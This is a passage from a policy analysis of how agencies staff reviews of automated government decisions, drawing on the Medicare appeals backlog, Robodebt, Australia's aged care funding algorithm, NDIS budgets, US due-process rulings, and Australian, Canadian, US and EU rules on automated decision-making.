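### What reduced the backlog

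The number of appeals waiting for a judge fell from more than 886,000 in 2015 to 417,198 in late 2018, according to the American Hospital Association, which had brought the case. The association also reported that recovery audit appeals had fallen from nearly 50,000 to 774.

The 774 figure appears to cover new appeals during the year, not all those still waiting. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Status Report and Response to Plaintiffs' Proposed Non-Deadline Remedies* (2018), filed on behalf of HHS, lists 661 new audit appeals in the first nine months of fiscal 2018. But it also reports that audit appeals made up 12.6 per cent of the queue, which would be over 50,000.

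The same filing makes it possible to separate the main causes of the fall, at least roughly.

| Change | Size | Effect by late 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements | More than 465,000 appeals | About as large as the whole fall in the backlog |
| Fewer audit appeals | From at least 216,000 in fiscal 2014 to about 14,000 in 2017 | Far fewer new cases for the judges |
| More judges | About 80 to be hired after March 2018 | Small, with most of the gain still to come |

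Settlements removed the most appeals. In 2014 Medicare offered hospitals 68 per cent of the value of certain denied claims if they withdrew their appeals. It paid about US$1.3 billion, and GAO estimates that the offer removed 243,389 appeals from the judges' queue. Some of these may have left the queue before the backlog was counted at 886,000, so the number settled can only be roughly compared with the fall in the backlog. The offer paid the same percentage whether a hospital's case was strong or weak, and nobody determined which of the denials had been wrong.

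The decline in audits stopped the queue from filling up again. New appeals to the judges fell by about 320,000 between fiscal 2014 and 2017, and recovery audits accounted for at least 200,000 of that fall. The decline continued after the audits resumed because HHS had limited the subjects that contractors could examine and how far back they could look. It also required contractors to be right more than 95 per cent of the time and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of first-level appeals. The 2014 halt gave temporary relief, but these changes probably did more to keep appeals down in the long run.

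New judges had little effect before late 2018. In fiscal 2017, existing judges received almost 113,000 appeals and decided about 85,000, so the backlog grew by 28,000. HHS expected the judges' capacity to rise by 23 per cent in 2018, to roughly 105,000 appeals, and to more than double by 2020. New appeals had dropped to about 63,000 a year. The judges could then reduce the backlog by deciding cases, though more because fewer appeals were arriving than because there were more judges.

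These figures come from a department that was trying to avoid a court order, so it had a reason to present its progress favourably. But the near disappearance of audit appeals is hard to dispute, because the hospital association reported much the same thing.

### Delay at the next level

HHS warned that if judges decided more appeals, the delay would move to the Medicare Appeals Council. About 10 per cent of the judges' decisions went on to the council in fiscal 2015, according to council officials. The council could decide almost 2,680 appeals a year and was already receiving more than three times as many as it decided. By February 2016 it had a backlog of more than six years' work.

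HHS later expected the judges to make 188,000 decisions a year. If 10 per cent of appellants continued to go further, the council would receive 18,800 appeals a year, seven times its capacity in 2016. The prediction came from officials who were asking for more money, and the share of appellants going further could have changed with the mix of cases. But the council clearly could not absorb a large increase. A pause rule should cover the whole wait, from the first challenge to the last appeal, because otherwise an agency can meet its limit by moving its backlog to another body.

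### Pauses for reasons other than a backlog

Australian officials and politicians have considered pauses for other reasons. In June 2017 a Senate committee recommended that the government pause Robodebt until it had fixed the flaws that made the system unfair to the people affected. The government kept the system running, and the department almost doubled the number of reviews it started each month.

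Pausing automation when the backlog grew might not have stopped Robodebt, because so many people with wrong debts never asked for a review. A pause triggered by tribunal decisions against income averaging, or by errors in a random sample of debts, would have had a much better chance of stopping it.

In 2024 Australia's employment department paused benefit cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework because of doubts about whether they were lawful. The framework penalises jobseekers who don't meet requirements such as attending appointments. More reviewers would not have removed the legal doubts. Such a pause has to last until the agency has corrected the decision process and dealt with the people already affected, even if the review queue is short.

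An agency therefore needs separate triggers for pausing automation over delay, error and illegality. If it paused because of delays, it can resume once it has enough reviewers for the challenges it expects. If it paused because of a software error, resuming just because the queue is short would produce the same wrong decisions again.

### Mass filing

If a long queue can stop automated decisions, people may try to create one. The fictional agency can complete 333 reviews a week, so about 2,670 challenges filed at once would push it to its eight-week limit, even if the queue had been empty. A group with a mailing list and a chatbot that drafts appeals could file that many in a few days.

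HHS made a related argument against the court's targets, saying that strict deadlines would encourage providers to file weak appeals and hold out for a settlement. Wilkins thought this was hard to test but plausible enough for the trial judge to consider. A few appellants could dominate the queue. In the first quarter of fiscal 2015, four suppliers of medical equipment and one state agency filed 51 per cent of the appeals that reached judges.

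People have less incentive to trigger a pause than a settlement, because a pause stops only new decisions. Someone who already has a debt gains nothing from it. Hospitals and other organisations that expect many more decisions could gain from one, so the risk is greater in programmes that deal with them.

A high volume of challenges is also weak evidence of abuse. Judges fully reversed the earlier decision in 54 per cent of the Medicare appeals they decided on the merits in fiscal 2014. Henderson pointed out that if providers thought appealing every denial was good business, it was probably because they often won. An agency that suspects a campaign can quickly review a random sample of the new challenges. If many succeed, the agency has a reason to pause regardless of the backlog. If almost all fail, it can publish the result and keep the automation running, while still giving each person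 an answer.

Grouping similar cases reduces the risk further. In Medicare, one patient's year-long rental of oxygen equipment could lead to twelve claims, twelve denials and twelve appeals, and winning the first appeal generally did not settle the rest. The judges' office offered to decide a sample of an appellant's claims and apply the result to all of them, but after a year only one appellant had agreed to take part. An agency would probably do better to group such cases itself and count them in its pause rule by the hours they will take.

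Wyden also mentioned a refundable filing fee, which would discourage providers from crowding out patients. Hospitals could pay it, but even a refundable fee would deter many people on low incomes from contesting a benefit decision.

A separate queue protects individuals without charging a fee. According to KFF Health News' *Medicare's Efforts To Curb Backlog Of Appeals Not Sufficient, GAO Reports*, the judges' office began putting patients' appeals first, and by 2016 patients waited an average of 68 days for a decision, compared with more than two years overall. An agency that serves both individuals and organisations should set a limit for each queue, because a single average could hide a very long wait in either.

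### Money left uncollected

A pause also delays the recovery of money that people or companies do owe. HHS told the appeals court that recovery auditors had identified and corrected US$3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013, or about US$70 million a week. At that rate, an eight-week pause would delay about US$560 million. HHS also said that providers had successfully contested only 9.3 per cent of the overpayments identified that year. Providers did not appeal every denial, so this figure does not measure how many were wrong, but it suggests that much of the money was recoverable.

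The agency could still collect most of the money after a pause, provided it has enough time left. In 2015 Medicare cut how far back auditors could look at some hospital claims from three years to six months. An eight-week pause would matter little under the three-year limit, but under the six-month limit some claims would become too old to audit before the pause ended. Lawmakers can prevent this by not counting the pause toward the limit, although people would then be unsure for longer whether they will face a debt.

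Carrying on with a large backlog has costs as well. Medicare could recover disputed money after the second appeal, before a judge had heard the case. GAO reports an official estimate that late decisions by judges cost Medicare an extra US$17.8 million in interest between fiscal 2010 and 2015. Providers had much more at stake. They had billed about US$6.6 billion for the claims in the queue in 2017, which might be worth roughly US$2.2 billion at the rates Medicare pays. Baxter Regional Medical Center in Arkansas had millions of dollars tied up in appeals, and said in 2014 that it could not afford intensive care beds or a new roof over its surgery department.

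During its eight-week pause, the fictional agency holds back 80,000 decisions, about 4,000 of which would have been wrong. It can use the time to recheck a sample and correct the most common mistakes before it issues the rest. If too much money is at risk for a complete stop, it can keep issuing the kinds of decisions that staff rarely find wrong when they recheck them, and hold back the others until reviewers catch up.

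## What a reviewer can change, and what happens while people wait

The staffing formulas assume that reviewers can correct wrong decisions, and that the correction will come in time to help the person who contested the decision. Both assumptions can be false even when an agency has enough reviewers. The reviewers may have no power to replace the software's result, or the agency may have collected the debt or stopped the benefit months before anyone opens the file.

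In Australia, tribunals that review a decision on its merits reconsider the whole decision and make it again. Carney (2026) notes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia relies more heavily on this kind of review than on the courts. But a tribunal must apply the law as it stands, so if the law prescribes a formula, the tribunal may have little left to decide.

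An automated decision can be wrong because someone entered the wrong facts, or because the formula suits most people but not the person being assessed. A reviewer who is only allowed to correct the facts and rerun the software will get the same answer whenever the formula is at fault.

Suppose 90 of the 150 wrong decisions people contest each week at the fictional agency come from wrong facts and 60 from the formula. Reviewers who can only order a rerun will correct the 90. They will still spend 180 hours a week, about seven people's work, on the other 60 without correcting any of them. The overturn rate falls from 34 to 21 per cent, so a manager may think the software has become more accurate.

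### Australia's aged care assessment tool

Support at Home pays for older Australians' care in their own homes. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has assigned each applicant a funding level based on interview answers that an assessor enters into the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the eight levels run from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. A person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

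An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision. That official has little choice, according to internal talking points in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). For ongoing home support, assessors must accept the algorithm's result unless they are recommending residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The department reads section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 as setting the criteria for each level and preventing anyone from approving a different level. A person who disagrees with the decision has 28 days to ask for a review.

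Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argued in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* that a reviewer can only order another assessment and have the system decide again. Even so, reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they either affirmed or altered, based on figures Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 requests. It varied or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing.

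This doesn't refute Chaney, because reviewers could have reached the new results by correcting the answers and rerunning the algorithm. If the department reads the rules correctly, a reviewer who agreed with every answer presumably could not choose another level.

The department received 989 review requests in about seven months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, or roughly ten times as many a month. The new law and the publicity probably account for some of the increase. The lack of an override may also contribute, since assessors can no longer change a result on the spot when they think it is wrong. A forecast based on the previous year's requests would have been far too low.

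Reviewers also need to see how the algorithm works. It uses information about what a person can do, how well their needs are already being met, and factors that complicate their care. In October 2025 a departmental official wrote that the rules did not include the equations for those complicating factors. The department published information about the algorithm a year later, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman said it was still unclear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce the results.

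The department argues for binding assessors because it wants people with similar needs to receive the same funding, and two assessors may well judge the same person differently. An opponent of restoring the override, quoted by Aged Care Insite, said that broad discretion could undermine fairness and slow access to care. These are real drawbacks, but if a formula gives the wrong result for an unusual combination of needs, it does so for everyone with that combination.

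The early evidence did not show that the algorithm could safely work without an override. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed data from a 2023 trial covering 22,002 assessments. It mainly considered whether the data could support a system running alongside human funding decisions. Its brief did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget.

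### Changes since the launch

In mid-2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party voted against it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill would let qualified assessors vary a result on clinical grounds. It would also give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they thought the algorithm had got their case wrong. That could bring a surge of old cases, which the department would need to forecast before the right took effect.

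The department instead began letting assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a workaround. Assessors can change the answers but still cannot change the result directly, so an assessor who is sure that the level is too low has a reason to adjust the answers until the software produces a higher one. That might help the person, but it would hide the formula's mistake from anyone who later used the records to improve the formula.

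Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported on the system on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered it unreasonably and that assessors had no legal authority to replace its results. He recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

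Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports the watchdog's view that many results were inappropriate. But his investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so nobody can yet say how many people an override would help.

The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower route for complex cases. The government expects a review for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Anderson doubted that the referral process announced in July would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying a Guardian report. A Senate committee has also called for an immediate change in the law, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

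Even a narrow referral route needs staff. The department cited more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. If assessors referred 1 per cent of that number in a year, officials would have 2,000 cases to decide, about 40 a week. Letting assessors override the result during the assessment would probably take less time per case, because they already know the person.

### Disability support budgets

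The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with disabilities, is moving towards a similar method. An official will accept an assessment of a person's support needs and use a prescribed formula to turn it into a total budget. Until now, reviewers have been able to consider individual supports in a person's plan.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) says that people keep their right to an internal review and then an appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal will stand "in the shoes of the original decision maker" and have the same powers. It will ask whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the formula correctly, and it can arrange a replacement assessment.

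However, according to the Guardian Australia report *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025), a manager told staff at the agency that runs the scheme that the tribunal would be able to send a plan back for another assessment but not amend it. Executives at the briefing then confirmed that most people would lose the chance to appeal their total funding to an outside body.

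The accounts agree that the main limit is that a tribunal that has to apply the same formula cannot award a larger budget just because the result seems inadequate. They don't make clear whether the tribunal or the agency sets the budget after a new assessment. The person gets an answer at the tribunal if it can set the budget itself, but if it has to return the case to the agency, they join another queue and may have to appeal again.

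A new assessment can also reduce a person's budget instead of increasing it. Some people with a wrong decision will therefore not ask for one, which lowers *w*, the share of wrong decisions that people contest. A 2026 government bill narrows another route, the unscheduled plan reassessment. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), people could request one only after a genuine and ongoing change, so someone whose needs had stayed the same but whose original assessment was wrong might not qualify.

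The government originally planned to start using the new method in mid-2026. My Plan Manager's *Reviewing NDIS decisions* now gives April 2027 as the expected date for adding the new assessment to planning for everyone over 16. Before then, the government could state plainly that the tribunal can set a final budget, and could let it depart from the formula in defined circumstances.

Reviewers also need a way to get the formula changed. Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but has neglected harm that affects many people at once. In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the aged care tool repeatedly failed to account for how quickly they were deteriorating. If those cases had been corrected one at a time, each person would have had to challenge the result and wait.

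### Putting a decision on hold

A hold on effect suspends a contested decision until the review ends. For a debt, the agency stops taking deductions, charging interest and sending the case to collectors. After the review, the agency collects the debt if the person loses and has nothing to refund if the person wins.

If the agency puts a benefit cut on hold during a review, it keeps paying the old amount. A person who loses the review may have to repay the difference, so a slow review can leave them with a new debt. A hold does little for someone whose first claim was refused, because there is no earlier payment to continue. To help them while they wait, the agency would have to make provisional payments.

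A new Support at Home applicant whom the algorithm places one level too low goes without roughly A$100 to A$385 of care each week. A later increase, even a backdated one, cannot provide the help with washing or meals that the person missed.

When a hold begins also matters. In the running example, only a fifth of challenges arrive in the first four weeks. If the agency starts deductions after four weeks and suspends them only when it receives a challenge, most challengers will already have lost money. It can avoid this by waiting until the deadline for challenges has passed, or by pausing deductions as soon as someone phones to question the decision.

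### Two rulings on hearings before benefits end

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York argued that the US Constitution required officials to wait for a full hearing before ending their payments. Under the existing procedure, recipients could object in writing but could not appear in person before the official who decided.

The Supreme Court ruled for the recipients. Justice William Brennan stressed in his opinion that welfare pays for food, housing and medical care. Someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting, and searching for food and shelter makes it harder to contest the decision. The court therefore required notice and a hearing before an impartial official, where recipients could speak and question witnesses against them.

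Brennan accepted that this would cost money, since the government would keep paying some ineligible people and have to hold more hearings. He thought the government could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well. Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that if payments were hard to stop, governments would investigate applicants for longer before starting to pay them, which would harm people in need.

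*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials decided that he was no longer disabled. He could respond in writing beforehand, but a hearing came only after the payments stopped. The court allowed this and set out what a judge should weigh:

- The private interest at stake, including how badly a wrong decision would hurt and for how long.
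- The risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it.
- The government's interest, including the money and staff the safeguard would require.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, considered the private interest weaker than in *Goldberg* because eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and a person in need could apply for welfare. He also thought medical reports were better suited to review on paper than disputes over whether a witness was telling the truth. On cost, he reasoned that most people would ask for a hearing if full payments continued until it took place.

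He recognised that a final decision could take more than a year. Brennan dissented, pointing out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture even though they could apply for welfare.

The parties in *Mathews* disagreed on how to measure the risk of error. The share of decisions reversed was 58.6 per cent among certain appealed cases and 3.3 per cent overall. Powell said such statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair. The lower figure counts every uncontested decision as correct, while the higher one covers only cases that people chose to pursue. Rechecking a random sample of decisions would provide better evidence for this part of the test.

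Staffing is relevant to the test because a longer queue prolongs the harm to someone without an income and makes a hold more expensive when the original decision was right. The test doesn't give an agency a formula, and the same benefit can matter much more to one person than to another.

*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, argues that agencies using automation now meet these duties only in form, sending reasons that nobody can contest and hearing appeals after the harm has happened. It describes Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. An automated system cut off her benefits after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

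### Why Medicare officials opposed a longer hold

During the Medicare appeals backlog, the Government Accountability Office recommended in a draft that the health department compare the costs and benefits of waiting to collect disputed money until after the third appeal, which a judge hears, instead of collecting it after the second. If the benefits outweighed the costs, the department would ask Congress for permission to wait.

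The department refused, according to a 2016 summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The department said more providers would appeal to the judges, making it harder to reduce the backlog there and at the fourth level. The auditors agreed that appeals would rise and dropped the recommendation.

The prediction was sensible, because a provider that could keep disputed money for years by filing one more appeal would have an obvious reason to file it. But some of the extra appeals would have been justified, and the judges were fully reversing 54 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. Dropping the recommendation, which had asked only for a comparison, meant that nobody had to estimate how much of the extra work would correct mistakes and how much would only delay payment.

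Collecting the money before appeals were decided might still have been the better choice. A large hospital chain can usually survive a delay that would leave a welfare recipient without food, although a small hospital might struggle. New appeals also faced a wait of many years, so pausing collection would have delayed repayment of a great deal of legitimate debt.

### Adding a hold to the load forecast

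A hold raises both challenge rates. It gives people with a wrong debt an immediate benefit from contesting it, which raises *w*, and it lets people with a correct debt postpone paying, which raises *r*, the share of right decisions that people contest.

Suppose the fictional agency's decisions all concern debts, which it collects at £30 a week. When it introduces a hold, *w* rises from 30 to 40 per cent and *r* from 3 to 5 per cent. These increases are assumptions, and a real agency would have to measure them in a pilot that includes the hold.

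| | No hold, 61 reviewers | Hold, 61 reviewers | Hold, 95 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges a week | 435 | 675 | 675 |
| Unchallenged errors a week | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| Challenges reviewers can decide a week | 508 | 508 | 792 |
| Expected wait after a year | Short and stable | 17 weeks and rising | Short and stable |
| Collected from each challenger during the wait | £30 a week | Nothing | Nothing |

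With the hold, people with wrong debts lose no money while they wait for a review. Without it, a four-week review would cost the 150 who challenge each week a total of £18,000 until the agency refunded them. The hold also leads another 50 people with wrong debts to challenge each week. People may still worry about the debt or put off other plans while they wait.

But the load rises by 55 per cent. If the agency keeps its 61 reviewers, the backlog grows by about 167 challenges a week. The agency also waits longer for money it is owed, because each week's challengers include 475 people with correct debts, and every extra week of waiting delays £14,250 of their payments. If the decisions were benefit cuts of the same size, the agency would pay out that £14,250 and might not get all of it back.

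A long queue can then lead to more challenges. Someone who wants to postpone paying a correct debt gains little from a two-week review but much more from a 17-week one. If *r* rises with the wait, the table understates the backlog, and the agency may have to pause new decisions sooner than it forecast.

Charging interest to people who lose would also deter those who are unsure whether they are right. The agency would do better to hire the extra 34 reviewers before the hold begins, or to issue fewer decisions until it has them. It can also keep collecting any part of a debt that the person accepts and suspend only the part in dispute.

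## What laws and official guidance require

Most current rules on automated decisions give people some way to challenge a decision, but almost none require the agency to have enough staff to handle the challenges. An agency that forecasts this workload, staffs for it and launches in stages usually does more than the rules require.

The table compares six instruments. The European Union's are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. Britain changed its version of the GDPR with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Canada has a directive for federal departments. In 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. Australia has no comparable law, so its row covers the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies.

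| Instrument | Load forecast | Review staffing | Staged volume | Pause rule | Right to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Ombudsman's guide | No | No | No | Partly: a plan for large-scale errors | Yes, as guidance |
| Canada: directive | No | Partly: a person decides high-impact cases | No | No | Existing routes only |
| US: OMB memorandum | No | No | No | Partly: stop if safeguards are missing | Yes, "when appropriate" |
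| UK: 2025 Act | No | No | No | No | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved |
| EU: GDPR | No | No | No | No | Yes, but often through national law |
| EU: AI Act | No | Partly: competent overseers | No | Partly: suspend use if it creates certain risks | No, only explanation and complaint |

Outside the table, Britain's Justice Impact Test does require a load forecast, but not for internal reviews.

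Two of the six documents, the AI Act and the OMB memorandum, might not have covered Robodebt, because they exclude software that only carries out rules written by people and Robodebt's central calculation was a division. The other four cover simple rules as well as machine learning.

### Australia's unfinished framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the Australian government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). The commission said that people affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to review, that departments should explain on their websites how the process works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including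 whether they are fair and whether people can use the systems (recommendation 17.2).

The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023, which committed it only to "consider" each reform. In the same response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recorded a firmer commitment to develop "a comprehensive and consistent legal framework".

Progress since then has been slow. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. That August, the Attorney-General's Department was still considering a framework, according to its summary *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government tasked the Attorney-General with leading the framework's development, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

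On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, the independent member of parliament who had criticised the aged care algorithm, introduced a bill for a mandatory framework. In her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that the framework the Royal Commission recommended still doesn't exist. A news report on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards. The Attorney-General's spokesperson said consultations were continuing.

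A new law could satisfy the wording of recommendation 17.1, which calls for a "clear" path to review, without adding any reviewers. Robodebt already had a path to review, from the department's review officers to the tribunal. Ms M, who contacted Centrelink at least eight times, was in that process and still waiting. If "clear" means only that people know where to send a challenge, an agency can comply while letting a backlog of challenges grow.

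Recommendation 17.2 has had even less effect. No Australian body is publicly known to have received the power it describes, although existing bodies do some of the work. GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved* describes how, in October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information, checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate, with examples people can understand. Such a list would help people recognise automated decisions they could contest.

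New South Wales went further than the federal government in 2021. It set up a committee that reviews agencies' proposals for custom-built AI before they deploy it, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Such a committee is well placed to demand a load forecast, because the agency can still change its budget or planned volume before launch.

The Royal Commission also recommended that Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it to (Recommendation 18.1). The government accepted that recommendation too. Pausing recovery would probably increase the number of challenges, but neither the recommendation nor the government's response includes an estimate of the increase.

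### The Ombudsman's guide

For now, agencies have to rely mainly on guidance. The *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025), which the Commonwealth Ombudsman updated with the OAIC and the Attorney-General's Department, states that people must have an opportunity to dispute automated decisions. If no law provides for a review, the agency should offer a review by a staff member. People should also be able to dispute the decision outside the agency, such as through the Ombudsman, a tribunal or a court.

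The guide's strongest advice is about large-scale errors. A single fault can produce many wrong decisions, which take a lot of time and staff to correct, so the guide advises agencies to plan for this before they start using a system. Their options include suspending the effect of the decisions, remaking each one, and waiving all of them.

To write such a plan, an agency would have to think about staffing. Suppose the fictional agency finds a fault after half a year and has to recheck all 260,000 decisions, at ten minutes each. Its 61 reviewers would need about 28 weeks and could handle no ordinary challenges in that time. The agency would probably conclude that it had to suspend the decisions first, and it is better to learn that before launch. But the guide doesn't tell agencies to do this calculation, and a growing backlog without a known error would not trigger the plan.

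Its checklist includes questions about funding for software maintenance, training for staff in new roles, and whether officers can decide cases manually if the system fails. Its only question about challenges is whether there are "review options for customers who dispute decisions", and an agency with a single reviewer could answer yes.

The checklist isn't mandatory, and the Australian Government Architecture, a government guide to digital standards, only encourages agencies to apply the Ombudsman's guide. The Ombudsman can investigate an agency and publish recommendations, but cannot order it to comply. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* records that his office published recommendations in August 2025 after investigating automatic cancellations of jobseekers' income support. Agencies face no penalty for ignoring the guide, but a court can still set aside a decision that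 breaks the law.

Guidance for people preparing new legislation has a similar gap. The *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, states that a law authorising automated decisions must name the holder of a position, such as a department's secretary, as ultimately responsible. Naming a responsible official doesn't ensure that the agency has enough staff to reconsider decisions. The office's 2026 note of the same title usefully raises the question of whether a person can appeal against an official's decision that replaces the software's. The aged care dispute shows why a law should settle that question, but the answer wouldn't determine how many reviewers the agency needs.

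### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. It applies to software that helps an official decide as well as software that decides alone, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone approve the result. The 2023 version sets four levels according to how seriously a decision could affect people.

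| Level | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | Software may | None specified |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may | None specified |
| III | High, hard to reverse and continuing | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

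Departments determine a system's impact level with a compulsory questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. A department that scores at least 80 per cent on the second group gets a 15 per cent deduction from its risk score. This can move a system from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction rewards good preparation, but it can remove the requirement that most limits the volume of decisions.

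At Levels III and IV, the directive makes staffing needs grow with the number of decisions. At ten minutes a check, the fictional agency would have to employ about 78 checkers or issue fewer decisions. Canada is therefore a partial exception to the general pattern, though the directive sets no minimum time for a check, so a department could comply by rushing the checks.

This requirement covers checks before a decision takes effect. For challenges afterwards, the 2023 version only requires departments to provide "any applicable recourse options". A department can comply by pointing people to an existing appeal route, even if the queue is long.

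*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024), a later draft revision, covers delays more fully. It would require departments to ensure that recourse is "timely, effective, and easy to access". They would also have to record complaints and cases where staff overrode the software, and use these records to correct problems. The records would improve the next load forecast, but they become available only after launch. Before using a system, a department would have to send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive. The secretariat could use that summary to ask about review capacity, although the draft doesn't list it as a topic.

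The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as strengthening senior officials' accountability and improving testing and monitoring. The Button Newsletter gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for older systems to comply, and notes that it arrived as the government was planning to cut about 40,000 public service jobs over five years. Those figures don't show how many of the lost jobs involve reviewing decisions. A department that loses reviewers while its software keeps running would need to lower its volume ceiling, but the directive doesn't require it to do so.

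If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, Canada's main law on public money. Both departments and officials can face consequences. These measures don't directly help a person who received a wrong decision, who still has to appeal or go to court.

### The American memorandum

OMB's April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to decide requests for critical federal benefits is high-impact.

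An agency with a high-impact system must follow minimum practices. It must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, and monitor it afterwards. It must also train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and consult the public. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

The word "timely" makes a long queue a compliance problem, which a right of appeal alone does not. But OMB doesn't specify a number of days or require an estimate of how many people will appeal. Training also doesn't ensure that there are enough staff. VA could train every claims examiner perfectly and still have too few to read the evidence behind 50,000 prepared claims a month.

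Agencies had a year to adopt the practices. If a high-impact system does not meet them, the agency must stop using the AI. This is the strongest consequence in any of the six instruments, because it ends use of the software instead of adding a fine or a critical report. In principle, an agency whose human reviews were no longer timely would have to switch off its AI until they were timely again.

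In practice, the agency largely judges its own compliance. Its chief AI officer decides whether the practices are in place and can waive one if, for example, following it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. OMB can press an agency to comply, and Congress or an inspector general can investigate, but the memorandum doesn't give the person affected a way to enforce it. That person must rely on the appeal rights in the law governing the benefit and on the constitutional right to a fair procedure that the Supreme Court considered in *Goldberg* and *Mathews*.

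The memorandum also lets an agency run a small, time-limited pilot without meeting every minimum practice, provided the agency's chief AI officer approves and tracks it. But a pilot without a proper appeal process cannot provide the challenge rate that a staged launch depends on.

The memorandum binds only federal agencies. States run unemployment insurance and make most Medicaid decisions, so the memorandum wouldn't have covered Michigan's fraud software even if that software had counted as AI.

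### Human intervention in data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

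A benefits agency normally relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people's rights. The GDPR's preamble mentions human intervention as one such measure, but national lawmakers decide the details. The strength of the right to human intervention therefore varies between countries, and in each country the ordinary rules on administrative appeals matter at least as much as Article 22.

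Article 22 is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could be an automated decision if a lender drew heavily on it when refusing a loan. A public agency therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an official accept whatever the software produces. But Article 22 doesn't apply if the official really considers the case.

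National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They can order an organisation to change how it processes data, or ban the processing, which would stop the automated decisions. They can fine it up to €20 million, or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for a company if that is higher, but each country chooses whether its public bodies can be fined. People can also seek compensation in court. If an authority found that requests for human intervention were going unanswered, it could suspend the processing, though the GDPR does not specify a backlog at which it must do so.

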